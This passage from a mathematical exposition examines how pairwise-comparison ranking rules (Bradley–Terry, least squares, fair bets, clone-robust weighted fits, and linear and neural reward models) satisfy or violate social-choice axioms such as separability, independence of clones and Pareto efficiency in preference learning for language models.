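Suppose such a rule violates independence. Then it ranks a at least as high as b on some dataset A, but ranks b above a on a dataset B that differs from A only in the comparisons between c and d. Consider four datasets: B, A with all results reversed, A with the names a and b exchanged, and B with both changes. Reversing the results reverses the ranking, because a dataset and its reversal add up to ties on every pair. So the rule ranks b at least as high as a on all four datasets, and strictly higher on B. By separability, it must rank b above a on their sum. But the wins and losses in the sum cancel on every pair, including c against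 d, so the rule must also tie a and b there, which is a contradiction.

Self-consistent rules can't be independent of irrelevant matches, so if they treat alternatives alike, they can't be separable in this sense either. Csató (2017), in *On the aggregation of incomplete preferences*, shows that they can't be separable even if they don't treat alternatives alike. He also shows that self-consistency conflicts even with *order preservation*, which requires separability only if every alternative's total number of comparisons changes by the same factor from one dataset to the other. This example adapts his proof, replacing draws with wins and losses so that every MLE exists.

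| Pair | Set 1 | Set 2 | Merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a against b | 2 : 2 | none | 2 : 2 |
| b against c | 2 : 2 | 1 : 3 | 3 : 5 |
| c against d | 2 : 2 | none | 2 : 2 |
| a against d | 2 : 2 | 2 : 2 | 4 : 4 |
| a against c | none | 1 : 3 | 1 : 3 |
| b against d | none | 2 : 2 | 2 : 2 |

Each alternative has eight comparisons in each set. In set 1, self-consistency ties all four. In set 2, it ties a and b, which have the same results against the same opponents, and puts c above d. Order preservation then requires a tie between a and b in the merged data, with c still above d. But in the merged data, half of a's comparisons are with d and a quarter with c, while half of b's are with c and a quarter with d. If we match b's even record against c in set 1 with a's even record against d, and pair off the rest, b has equal results against stronger opponents. Self-consistency therefore puts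 b above a, which contradicts the tie.

The Bradley–Terry fit to the merged data puts b about 0.08 above a. If a had done very slightly better than b in each set, the fit would put a ahead in both sets but b ahead after merging. So collecting the same number of answers about every alternative does not prevent such reversals.

Some rules satisfy separability under a stronger restriction on the data. *Result consistency* requires separability only when the two datasets have the same pattern of comparisons, meaning that their comparison counts differ by the same factor for every pair. Least squares satisfies this axiom. For example, if the two datasets have identical comparison counts, the merged ratings are the averages of the separate ratings.

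Whether generalized row sum satisfies result consistency depends on how one chooses ε. In an example from Csató, a has 1.5 wins in two games with b, a and c drew their only game, and b won all three games with c. With ε = 1/3, a and b tie at 2. If this dataset is merged with an exact copy of itself and ε stays at 1/3, a scores about 4.54 and b about 3.94, so the tie breaks even though the copy adds no new information. Halving ε when the number of comparisons doubles preserves the tie. The bound 1/(M(k − 2)) halves automatically in this case, so always setting ε equal to the bound ensures result consistency.

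Bradley–Terry fails result consistency, as the earlier chain of four alternatives showed, but it does keep agreement on equal-count data.

Fair bets fails even when every pair of players has met exactly once. Suppose there are four players. Player b beat a and c and drew with d, a beat c, c beat d, and d beat a. The stakes are in the ratio 1 : 10 : 2 : 4 for a, b, c and d, so c ranks above a. If we reverse every result, the ratio becomes 6 : 1 : 7 : 5, and c still ranks above a. Merging the two datasets leaves every pair tied, so all four players tie, although c ranked above a in both. Csató reports that González-Díaz and colleagues regard the failure to reverse the ranking as the main weakness of fair bets.

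All the rules here satisfy a minimal additivity condition, that if all alternatives tie in each of two datasets, they also tie in the sum. But every rule except row sum fails the slightly stronger condition that if two *particular* alternatives tie in both datasets, they also tie in the sum.

### Which rules do best

González-Díaz and colleagues compared ranking methods for general tournaments, including the five rules above. They replaced row sum with the average result per game and fixed ε at its upper bound. Csató counts 14 properties in their study. They concluded that the Bradley–Terry MLE is among the best-performing methods and that the less familiar generalized row sum also performs well. The following table covers the properties discussed here, based on results by Chebotarev and Shamis, results by Csató, and the arguments above.

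| Property | Row sum | Generalized row sum | Least squares | Fair bets | Bradley–Terry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversing all results reverses the ranking | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Order of win totals on equal-count data | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Self-consistency | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Self-consistent monotonicity | no | if ε is within the bound | no | no | yes |
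| Independence of irrelevant matches | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Order preservation | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Result consistency | yes | if ε shrinks as counts grow | yes | no | no |

Counting how many properties each rule satisfies would be misleading, because the properties are not equally desirable. Row sum satisfies five of the seven, but two of those are independence of irrelevant matches and order preservation, which no self-consistent rule can satisfy. Anyone who wants a ranking to account for the strength of opponents has to accept a rule that fails both.

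Csató notes that the properties in his study of additivity don't distinguish least squares from generalized row sum with a suitable ε. Self-consistent monotonicity does, and it is a reason to avoid least squares whenever strong and weak alternatives meet often. The choice between generalized row sum and Bradley–Terry depends on the data. Generalized row sum handles undefeated alternatives without a penalty term and preserves agreement between datasets with the same pattern of comparisons when they are combined, but it adjusts only slightly for opponents' strength when each alternative has met only a few of many others. Bradley–Terry adjusts fully and has no ε to choose, so it seems better for sparse data with very unequal schedules.

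## How duplicates and the choice of pairs change the ranking

A Bradley–Terry fit adjusts for the strength of opponents by giving each alternative a single utility. When people disagree, an alternative can do well against one opponent and badly against another in a pattern that single utilities can't reproduce. How the fit ranks two alternatives can then depend on which others are in the dataset and on how often people compared each pair, even with unlimited answers.

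### A copy of c reverses the order of a and b

Suppose 60% of people prefer a to b, 50% prefer a to c and 65% prefer b to c, and every pair has the same number of comparisons. The table shows each alternative's share of wins, first without and then with an exact copy of c.

| Alternative | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total | Against the copy | New total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
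| a | | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| b | 0.40 | | 0.65 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 1.70 |
| c | 0.50 | 0.35 | | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.35 |

Without the copy of *c*, Bradley–Terry scores *a* about 0.07 above *b*. Adding the copy puts *b* about 0.10 above *a*, even though nobody's preferences have changed. This happens because *b* does better than *a* against *c*, and the copy makes that advantage count twice.

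Uneven sampling of pairs can have the same effect without a copy. Suppose people compare c with a and with b N times each, but compare a with b only m times. Because a and b are compared with c equally often, their order still depends only on their win totals, which are 0.6m + 0.5N for a and 0.4m + 0.65N for b. So b ranks first whenever m is less than three quarters of N. With N = 100 and m = 20, the fit gives b a utility about 0.32 higher than a's. Adding a copy of c is a special case. The fit gives c and its copy the same utility, so adding the copy is equivalent to doubling the comparisons with c, which makes m half of N.

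No single Bradley–Terry model can produce these percentages, because a beats b but does worse than b against c. If such a model had generated the answers, a large enough dataset would give the right order whichever pairs people compared.

When both members of each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, the fit ranks alternatives by their chance of beating an opponent drawn from that distribution. In this example, b comes first when c and its copies make up more than 40% of the draws. Frequency also matters in linear reward models, and Hollender and Kraiczy study whether a better choice of comparisons can restore Pareto efficiency in those models.

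### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Kenneth Arrow's *independence of irrelevant alternatives* rules out all such effects. It requires that the order of a and b depend only on how people compare a with b. For pairwise data, this means that if two datasets have the same n(a, b) and the same n(b, a), the rule must order a and b the same way in both. (Independence of irrelevant matches, from the previous section, is weaker because it lets the results of a and b against c matter.)

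The axiom is too strong, because a rule that treats all alternatives alike can satisfy it only by always tying everything. In a dataset where a beats b 6:4, b beats c 6:4 and c beats a 6:4, the three alternatives are in identical situations, so the rule must tie them. The axiom then requires a tie between any two alternatives with a 6:4 result, in every dataset. The same argument works for any other result. Arrow's theorem of 1951 sets a similar limit for complete rankings. With three or more alternatives, a rule that satisfies this axiom and respects unanimous preferences must always follow the same single voter.

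"Independence of irrelevant alternatives" is also the name of a condition on one person's choices, which requires the odds of choosing a over b to be the same whatever other options are available. Arrow's axiom instead constrains the aggregation rule.

### Independence of clones

In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed a more modest axiom for elections, *independence of clones*. A set of candidates are *clones* if no voter ranks anyone outside the set between two of them. The axiom requires that removing one of several clones does not change whether a given candidate outside the set wins, or whether the winner comes from the set.

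The percentages above could come from twenty voters: five rank the candidates a > b > c, five b > a > c, three b > c > a and seven c > a > b. The Borda rule gives a 22 points, b 21 and c 17. Suppose a second version of c stands, every voter ranks it next to c, and half the voters prefer each version. Then a has 32 points, b has 34 and each version of c has 27, so the winner changes from a to b.

Clones need not be equally good. If all twenty voters rank c just above its clone, c gets 37 points and moves from last place to first. Under Borda, c's supporters could therefore make c win by nominating a slightly worse version of it.

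Copeland and Kemeny also fail the axiom. Suppose a beats b 65:35, b beats c 70:30 and c beats a 60:40. Copeland ties all three, but if a copy of c is added, b beats two others and wins alone. Kemeny puts a first, because the ranking a, b, c contradicts 125 comparisons and b, c, a contradicts 135. With the copy placed next to c, the totals become 215 and 205, so b comes first instead. These totals leave out the even split between c and its copy. Tideman's own *ranked pairs* rule accepts majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. It puts a first with or without the copy, because copying c changes the number of majorities but not their size.

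Failures may be uncommon in ordinary elections. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) tested voting rules on real data, including figure-skating and deliberation datasets, using both pairs of candidates that were near-clones and pairs that were not. In every dataset, all the rules satisfied a weak version of the axiom for more than 90% of pairs, but they violated a stronger version more often.

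### Near-duplicates in reward learning

Tideman's definition doesn't carry over directly to data about chatbot answers. Respondents usually compare pairs instead of submitting full rankings, and a language model rarely repeats an answer exactly, though it often produces one that differs by a synonym. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) therefore defines a version for near-duplicates.

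Each alternative has a position in a space S of all possible alternatives. For text, the position could be an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. One assumption is that each person's utilities for two alternatives differ by at most a constant times the distance between them. Another is that the dataset is *representative*, meaning that the observed share of wins on each pair equals the true share in the population.

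A rule is *robust to approximate clones* if for every finite set M of alternatives and every δ > 0 there is an ε > 0 with the following property. Add a new alternative x′ within distance ε of some x in M. Let u be the utilities that the rule fits to a representative dataset before the addition, and v the utilities afterwards. Then

|v(x) − v(x′)| ≤ δ, and |v(y) − u(y)| ≤ δ for every y in M.

This condition covers all the utilities, whereas Tideman's axiom concerns only the winner. It still allows two alternatives with nearly equal utilities to swap places when the new alternative is close to an existing one but not identical. An exact copy is within every ε of the original, so adding it must not change any of the utilities.

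### Why the standard fit is not robust

The standard method in this setting is a Bradley–Terry fit that weights every pair equally and adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared utilities. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method isn't robust, using an example with three groups of people.

| Alternative | Group 1 (40%) | Group 2 (30%) | Group 3 (30%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | ln 100 | ln 10 | 0 |
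| b | ln 10 | 0 | ln 100 |
| c | 0 | ln 100 | ln 10 |

If each person answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% and c beats a 55%. Counting half a win for each alternative against itself, a has 1.59 wins, b has 1.50 and c has 1.41. After an exact copy of c is added, a has 2.04 and b has 2.14. The fit ranks the alternatives by these totals, so b moves ahead of a. Making ε smaller doesn't prevent this, because the copy is at distance zero from c.

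The penalty causes a second failure, even when everybody agrees. Suppose a's true utility is 1 above b's for everyone, and λ = 1. The fitted gap is 0.31 with only a and b, but 0.40 after adding a copy of b, because the extra comparisons weaken the penalty relative to the data.

### Weights from nearest regions

The *weighted MLE* of Procaccia and colleagues gives each alternative y a weight w(y), equal to the fraction of S that lies closer to y than to any other alternative in the dataset. It then maximises

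Σ w(x) · w(y) · p(x, y) · ln F(u(x) − u(y)) − (λ/2) · Σ w(x) · u(x)²,

where p(x, y) is the share of comparisons that x won against y, F is logistic and the first sum runs over all ordered pairs. Two neighbours divide between them roughly the weight that one would have had alone.

In the paper's example, S is a square with sides of length 1, and the dataset contains three of its corners. The fourth alternative, at (0.9, 1), is a near-duplicate of the one at (1, 1).

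| Alternative | Weight before | Weight after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | | 0.395 |

The new alternative takes almost all the weight of the similar one already in the set. This matters little because people judge the two almost alike, and their combined weight rises only from 0.375 to 0.420.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted MLE is robust to approximate clones, with utilities changing by at most a constant times √ε. Halpern and colleagues state the result assuming that the pooled shares p(x, y) change smoothly with position, an assumption that does not refer to individual utilities.

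A short argument shows why it works. At the optimum, every alternative y satisfies

Σ w(z) · p(y, z) = λ · u(y) + Σ w(z) · F(u(y) − u(z)),

with the sums running over all alternatives z and p(y, y) = 1/2. Now add x′ very close to x. These two have almost the same shares, so they satisfy almost the same equation and get almost the same utility. Their combined weight is close to x's old weight, so the left side hardly changes for any other alternative. Consider the alternative whose utility rose most. Its chance of beating each of the others is at least as high as before, so the sum on the right can't have fallen by more than the slight change in weights allows. Its rise, multiplied by λ, must therefore be small. The same reasoning limits how far any alternative can fall.

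The equation also shows that the rule ranks alternatives by their weighted share of wins. The weights have the same effect as drawing both members of each pair with probabilities w. With unlimited data drawn that way, an ordinary fit with the same weighted penalty would give the same utilities. If all the weights are equal, the order is again the Borda order.

### The "Describe Paris" experiment

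Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". The language model gpt-4o-mini wrote short descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated the respondents. 40% of the respondents really liked romance, were mildly interested in art and were very uninterested in food. Another 30% ranked food first, then romance, then art, and the last 30% ranked art first, then food, then romance.

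The first dataset had 1,000 comparisons between descriptions on random topics. The second was similar but added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, which raised the share of descriptions about eating from a third to about half. The researchers trained small neural networks to predict utilities from embeddings and averaged the results over 20 runs. The standard method gave romance the highest average utility on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. With the weighted method, the averages for the three topics were roughly the same on both datasets.

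The result confirms that the theory can apply to text, even though each description appeared in only one comparison. But the simulated population closely follows the three groups in the proof, with romance as a, art as b and food as c. If the respondents had always followed their stated tastes, romance would have beaten art 70:30, art would have beaten food 70:30, and food would have beaten romance 60:40. In such a cycle, a small change in sampling easily changes the leader. Procaccia and colleagues say the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

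### Who decides what is similar

The weighted rule needs a position for every alternative, a measure of distance and a boundary for S. None of these come from the data, and the choice of them can determine the ranking. In the first example, a, b and c could lie on a line at 0, 0.4 and 1. If S runs from 0 to 1, c has a weight of 0.3 and a ranks first. If S runs from 0 to 1.5, c has a weight of 0.53 and b ranks first, although the alternatives and the answers are the same.

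In the Paris experiment, S was a 1,500-dimensional unit cube. A random point in it is about 22 away from the origin, while the embeddings have a length of about 1, so nearly all of S is far from any real description. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that the cube may include many points that aren't reasonable answers. They also tried a space closer to the observed embeddings, and romance again ranked first on both datasets. That is reassuring for this example, but anyone using the method still has to choose S.

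*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) proposes a general way to construct other weights in Euclidean spaces, starting from axioms that require symmetry, continuity and that similar elements share weight. Any method of this kind depends on the distance used, and two answers that differ only by the word "not" may have similar embeddings but opposite meanings. Nearest-region weights also allow a new kind of manipulation, because an odd answer in an empty part of S gets a large weight. Someone who wants b to win could add an outlier that b beats but a doesn't.

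Letting common alternatives count for more is sometimes reasonable. If the comparisons are between a chatbot's own answers, an ordinary fit ranks each answer by its chance of beating a typical one, which may be what a developer wants. Correcting for duplicates makes more sense when their number is an accident of data collection, or when someone could add them on purpose.

### Which other axioms the weighted rule satisfies

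Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted MLE is robust and that it orders alternatives by weighted share of wins. They don't examine whether it satisfies Pareto efficiency, monotonicity, pairwise majority consistency or separability, but most of these questions can be answered from the equation above when every pair has been compared and all weights are positive.

Pareto efficiency holds, even in the version stated in terms of shares, which an ordinary fit can violate, because an alternative with better shares also has a higher weighted share. Strong monotonicity also holds. An added win of a over b doesn't affect the weights and changes the left side of the equation only for a and b, so the shorter monotonicity proof for Bradley–Terry works with little change.

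Pairwise majority consistency fails, because with equal weights the rule follows the Borda order. Separability holds, as it does for an ordinary fit, if both datasets contain the same alternatives and each has the same number of comparisons for every pair. With uneven counts it can fail. Suppose all weights are equal, and a and b each win half of their comparisons with each other. In the first dataset, a beats c in 9 of 10 comparisons and b beats c in 80 of 100. In the second, a beats c in 30 of 100 and b beats c in 2 of 10. The rule ranks a above b in each dataset. In the merged data, however, a wins 35% of its comparisons with c and b wins 75%, so the rule ranks b above a.

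## Why linear reward models can override a unanimous preference

A linear reward model computes an alternative's utility from its features, so it can score alternatives that nobody has compared. But changing one utility usually changes others too, which is why an added win could hurt the winner in an earlier example. Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward model can also violate Pareto efficiency, by ranking alternative a below b even though every voter prefers a to b.

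### Rankings that no weights produce

Ge and colleagues call their setting *linear social choice*. Each alternative x has d known features x₁, …, x_d, and the model has one weight θ for each feature. The utility is the weighted sum

u(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d.

When the alternatives are a chatbot's answers, the features could be an embedding of the prompt and answer that stays fixed while the weights are fitted.

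A ranking is *feasible* if some choice of weights produces it without ties. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with one feature, which is 0 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c. A positive weight gives the ranking c, b, a, and a negative weight gives a, b, c. The other four rankings are not feasible, so b can never come first or last.

With two features, three alternatives that don't lie on a line can have any ranking, but with more alternatives some rankings are again infeasible. As the weight vector turns through a full circle, each pair of alternatives ties at two opposite directions and changes order there. With n alternatives there are at most n(n − 1) such directions, so at most n(n − 1) rankings are feasible. For ten alternatives, that is at most 90 of more than 3.5 million possible rankings. *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (Cover, 1967) gives a recurrence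 for the exact number with any number of features, for points in general position.

Nasipuri and colleagues note that a linear reward model with d features can produce any ranking of at most d + 1 alternatives in general position. But datasets for training language models usually have far more alternatives than features.

### The axioms and the theorem

Ge and colleagues assume that every voter submits a complete, feasible ranking, as if each voter had their own weights. The rule must also return a feasible ranking. Pareto efficiency again requires the rule to respect unanimous preferences, but pairwise majority consistency now applies only when the majority ranking is feasible.

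This restriction is necessary because the majority ranking may be infeasible even when every ballot is feasible. Ge and colleagues give an example with three features and seven alternatives. Six alternatives have 1 or −1 in one feature and 0 in the other two, and the seventh, z, has 1/4 in all three. Three voters each rank a different alternative first and z second, so z beats every other alternative by majority. But z's utility is a quarter of the sum of the three weights, which is at most three quarters of the largest absolute weight. One of the other six alternatives always has utility equal to the largest absolute weight, so z can't come first.

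The theorem covers rules that minimise a total loss

Σ n(x, y) · ℓ(u(y) − u(x)),

with the sum running over all ordered pairs. The function ℓ gives the loss from a comparison that x won, depending on how far the model puts y above x. For a random utility model, ℓ(t) = −ln F(−t), and minimising the total loss is the same as maximising the likelihood.

Ge and colleagues prove that such a rule violates both Pareto efficiency and majority consistency if ℓ is convex, takes a value below ℓ(0), and is either nondecreasing or strictly convex. The result covers every random utility model with a log-concave F, including Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller, as well as the hinge loss, which is zero once the winner leads by a fixed margin. When utilities are free, majority consistency already fails but Pareto efficiency holds, so only the Pareto failure is new.

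### A near-copy that everybody prefers

The proof uses three alternatives on which two groups disagree completely, and near-copies of them. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that copying one alternative is enough. In the following example, three voters each compare every pair once. The columns "Voters 1 and 2" and "Voter 3" give utilities that produce those voters' rankings, using weights of (1, 4) and (−1, 0) respectively. The last column gives the Bradley–Terry fit, which has weights of about (0.318, 0.225).

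| Alternative | Features | Voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3 | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.86 |
| b | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.54 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.02, 0.01) | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.004 |

All three voters rank c′ above c, but the fit ranks c′ below c. The majority ranking is a, b, c′, c. This ranking is feasible because two voters submitted it, so the fit also violates pairwise majority consistency.

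The three voters agree only on how to rank c and c′. Their answers on the other pairs largely determine the two weights, and the first weight is positive because two of the three voters prefer a to b. Compared with c, c′ has slightly less of the first feature and more of the second, by an even smaller amount. At the fitted weights, the loss on the first feature is larger than the gain on the second, so the model ranks c above c′ even though every voter prefers c′.

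The gap between c′ and c is tiny, but the same error can be much larger for alternatives outside the dataset. For example, a new alternative with features (−1, 0.5) differs from c in the same direction as c′ but by fifty times as much. With the weights given above, all three voters would prefer it to c, but its fitted reward is 0.21 lower than c's.

### The general proof and a correction

Ge and colleagues place a, b and c as in the table. A share p of the voters, more than half, rank them a, b, c, and the rest rank them c, b, a. They choose p based on the loss function so that every best fit ranks a strictly above b. Since a and b differ only in the first feature, where a is higher by 1, the first weight equals the difference in their rewards, which is positive.

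Next, all three alternatives get a copy. At first, each copy has exactly the same features as its original. Each comparison between two different originals now occurs in four versions, and a comparison between an original and its copy adds the same loss whatever the weights. So the best weights don't change. Now move the copies slightly, by (−ε, 0) for a and b and by (−ε, δε) for c. At the old weights, the utility of c′ minus that of c is

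ε · (δθ₂ − θ₁).

If δ is small enough, this is negative for every best fit. The best weights change continuously as the copies move, so for small enough ε the fit still puts c′ below c. The larger group of voters ranks a, a′, b, b′, c′, c and the smaller group ranks c′, c, b′, b, a′, a, so every voter ranks c′ above c.

The published proof contains a mistake in showing that the larger group's ranking is feasible. It uses weights of (1, 1) and lists the utility of c′ as (1 − δ)ε, but the correct value is −(1 − δ)ε. Since δ is less than 1, these weights put c above c′, the reverse of the larger group's ranking. Weights of (1, 2/δ) do produce the stated ranking. They give c′ a utility of −ε + 2ε = ε, compared with 0 for c, and leave a, a′, b and b′ above both in the right order. Nasipuri and colleagues also note that the proof contains an incorrect value of θ and can be corrected. The summary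 by Hollender and Kraiczy repeats the weights (1, 1).

The theorem still holds because the loss depends only on the rankings, and the rest of the proof doesn't use the larger group's weights. But some correction is necessary, because the theorem assumes that all voters submit feasible rankings, and the majority axiom applies only if the larger group's ranking is feasible.

### Why exchanging two utilities no longer works

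With free utilities, Pareto efficiency holds because exchanging the utilities of two wrongly ordered alternatives improves the fit. In the example with three voters, exchanging those of c and c′ would indeed raise the log-likelihood, by about 0.012. But no weights produce the exchanged utilities. The features in the table imply that

u(c′) − u(c) = 0.01 · (u(b) − u(c)) − 0.03 · (u(a) − u(b)),

whatever the weights. Once a, b and c have their utilities, c′ has no freedom left. It ranks above c exactly when the gap from c up to b is more than three times the gap from b up to a. In the fit, these gaps are 0.54 and 0.32, so c′ ranks below c.

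The unanimous preference for c′ over c is therefore also information about the sizes of other gaps. The fit estimates those gaps mainly from how often a, b and c beat one another among voters with opposite tastes, and it doesn't treat the unanimous preference as a firm constraint. Even a single consistent person's answers can leave the gaps uncertain. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, prove that for many ways of drawing the pairs, no method can recover the weights from a reasonable number of comparisons, even if the answers contain no errors.

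If c′ could have any utility, the Bradley–Terry fit to the same answers would put it about 1.14 above c. So the theorems of Noothigattu and colleagues and of Ge and colleagues don't contradict each other. Noothigattu and colleagues' theorem applies whenever the features allow every assignment of utilities, up to a common shift. Three alternatives in the plane allow this if they don't lie on a line, but the four in the example don't.

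### Disagreement limits the weights

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure by comparing the size of the weights to a budget. When voters disagree about a pair, the loss includes a term for each side. A large reward gap in either direction would increase the loss by making some voter's answer very improbable, so the fitted model keeps the gap small. If the feature differences within the disputed pairs span the feature space, they limit all the weights.

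Without such limits, the model could satisfy a unanimous preference between two similar alternatives by using very large weights. In the example, giving c′ a lead of 1 over c would require a gap of at least 25 between a and b or between b and c. The voters are split 2:1 on both pairs, so with a gap of 25, at least one of their answers would have a log-likelihood of about −25. Ranking c′ above c can improve the log-likelihood of the three unanimous answers by at most 3 ln 2, or about 2.1, over a tie.

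The pairs therefore share a limited number of weights, and fitting one pair better can mean fitting another worse. Pairs with long difference vectors have more influence on the fit, because a small change in the weights has a large effect on their reward gap. Directions with many comparisons also have more influence. In the example, the fit ranks c′ above c only if voters compare this pair more than about four times as often as every other pair. Moving c′ further from c, to (−0.1, 0.05), also corrects the order, without extra comparisons.

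Hollender and Kraiczy use a simpler case to show that a limit on the weights can cause the failure on its own. There is one voter, and the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1. For example, let the voter's weights be (0.5, 1) and the alternatives be a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The voter's utilities are 0.5 for a, 0.05 for c and 0 for b, so the voter ranks them a, c, b.

Comparing a with b and a with c favours a large first weight. Comparing c with b favours a larger second weight, but c and b are so close that this comparison has little influence. The best Bradley–Terry weights under the constraint are about (0.998, 0.055). They give utilities of 1.00 to a, 0 to b and −0.09 to c, which reverses the order of b and c. The voter's own weights, scaled to meet the constraint, rank all three correctly but have a lower log-likelihood (−1.68 compared with −1.34), because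 ordering b and c correctly raises the likelihood less than the smaller lead of a over both lowers it.

These three alternatives don't lie on a line, so a linear model could assign them any utilities if its weights were unconstrained. Having enough features therefore doesn't guarantee that the model respects a unanimous preference if the fit also restricts the weights. A penalty on large weights, which is common in practice, can have the same effect.

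### Polynomials and small neural networks

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomial reward models of any fixed degree, although more flexible than linear ones, still violate both axioms for every loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at 0. The violations occur even with only two features and three voters.

The proof for degree k uses three voters. Two care only about the first feature, and the third cares only about the second. There are k(k + 1) + 2 alternatives, or 8 for quadratic polynomials and 112 for degree ten. The voters agree on only one pair, alternative p at (δ, δ) and alternative q at (0, 0). All three prefer p because it is slightly better on both features.

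We first set δ = 0, so that p and q coincide, and find the best utilities that any model could assign under this restriction. We then place every other alternative so that its best utility equals minus the sum of its two features. The polynomial −x₁ − x₂ therefore gives every alternative its best utility. The remaining alternatives lie on k lines, with k + 1 on each, so no other polynomial of degree k or less fits as well.

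When p moves slightly away from q, the best polynomial changes only slightly. Near p and q, it still decreases as either feature increases, so it ranks p below q, although each voter likes one feature and is indifferent to the other. The polynomial also violates the majority ranking, which is the same as the first two voters' ranking.

Flexibility can still help. On any particular dataset, a polynomial of high enough degree can give every alternative any utility, and the exchange argument then works. The failure arises when the degree is fixed in advance, because the dataset can then be too large for the polynomial to do this.

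Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant and replaces negative results by 0. The network then outputs a weighted sum of the units' results. For every number of units k ≥ 2, there is a bound on the parameters such that networks within that bound can violate Pareto efficiency. Each unit is flat on one side of a line and sloped on the other, so k units divide the plane into at most 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 regions, and the network is linear in each. The proof uses blocks of alternatives with three times as many members as there are regions, so at least three members of each block share a region. Since these members don't lie on a line, their utilities determine the network in that region. This forces every optimal network to behave the same way around the pair that everybody agrees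 on.

With two units, the construction needs 27 alternatives. The theorem proves the failure only for a suitable bound, and it covers only Pareto efficiency. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that deeper networks and transformers on fixed features also fail.

The network result applies to networks with the lowest possible loss. Training may stop at a different network, which could be better or worse on this axiom. Developers also often adjust the features during training, and a theorem about fixed features doesn't cover that case.

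### Where unanimous preferences occur

Unanimity becomes less likely as more people judge the same pair, so the axiom may rarely apply in a large survey. Hollender and Kraiczy consider it more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI training method, a language model judges which of two answers better follows a given principle. If the principles are helpfulness and harmlessness, one answer will often be better on both. A reward model that violates the axiom then gives the higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful, which is hard to defend as a compromise.

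Nasipuri and colleagues measured violations in data from real people. In their dataset, groups of five people ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic. They sampled 500 topics at a time, giving 2,000 statements with 768 features each, and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry model. The model reversed about 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences they tested. Different linear weights on the same data reversed only about 0.4% of the unanimous preferences, so the features alone can account for at most a fifth of the model's reversals of unanimous preferences.

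## Ways to restore the axioms in linear reward models

If every voter's ranking comes from a linear reward model, any one voter's weights respect every unanimous preference. An ordinary fit can still produce weights that violate some of these preferences. Possible fixes are to change the answers used in the fit, replace the fit with a voting rule, allow nonlinear utilities, or control which comparisons people make.

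### Fitting to majority results

One can replace all the answers on a pair with a single win for the majority's choice, as Xiao and colleagues proposed for unrestricted utilities. Ge and colleagues analyse the linear version, which chooses weights to minimise

Σ ℓ(u(y) − u(x)),

with the sum running over the pairs in which x beat y by majority. They prove that it satisfies pairwise majority consistency for every nondecreasing loss ℓ that falls below ℓ(0) somewhere. If the majority ranking is feasible, some weights order every pair correctly, and multiplying them by a large number brings every term as close as we like to its lowest possible value. Weights that misorder a pair pay at least ℓ(0) for it. In the previous section's example, the ordinary fit put c above its near-copy c′, although everybody preferred c′. The majority ranking a, b, c′, c is feasible there, so the new fit returns it.

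This guarantee depends on letting the weights grow without limit. We have seen that a fit with weights of fixed length can contradict a single voter's answers. When there is only one voter, the majority results are the same as that voter's answers, so replacing the answers with majority results doesn't change the fit.

Ge and colleagues prove that every majority-only rule still violates Pareto efficiency when the output must be feasible, although the Copeland rule satisfies it when all rankings are allowed. Their proof uses four features and nine alternatives. For each feature i, alternative pᵢ has 1 in that feature, nᵢ has −1, and both have 0 in the others. The ninth alternative, z, has 1/5 in all four features. As in the previous section's example with seven alternatives, z can't come first in any feasible ranking.

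Each of five voters ranks one of the p's first, z second, the other p's next, and then the n's in the reverse order of the p's. The table gives four possible sets of ballots, showing only the order of the p's by their numbers.

| Never ranked first | Order of the p's on the five ballots |
| --- | --- |
| p₁ | 2134, 3124, 3241, 4123, 4123 |
| p₂ | 1234, 1234, 3241, 3241, 4123 |
| p₃ | 1234, 1234, 2341, 2341, 4123 |
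| p₄ | 1234, 1234, 2413, 2413, 3412 |

All four sets have the same majority results. For instance, p₁ beats p₂ and p₄ beats p₁ in each of them, and z beats everything. A majority-only rule therefore returns the same ranking for all four. If this ranking puts p₁ above z, it contradicts all five voters in the first set, where nobody ranks p₁ first. The other sets rule out p₂, p₃ and p₄ in the same way, and every voter in every set prefers z to all the n's. Whatever the rule puts above z, it violates Pareto efficiency on at least one set. (Ge and colleagues describe the majorities as forming an infeasible ranking, but in fact p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ form a cycle. The proof works either way.)

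### A Copeland rule with unanimous preferences built in

A Pareto-efficient linear rule must therefore distinguish unanimous majorities from other majorities. Ge and colleagues propose such a rule, called *leximax Copeland subject to PO* (Pareto optimality).

1. List every pair on which all voters agree, and count each alternative's majority wins.
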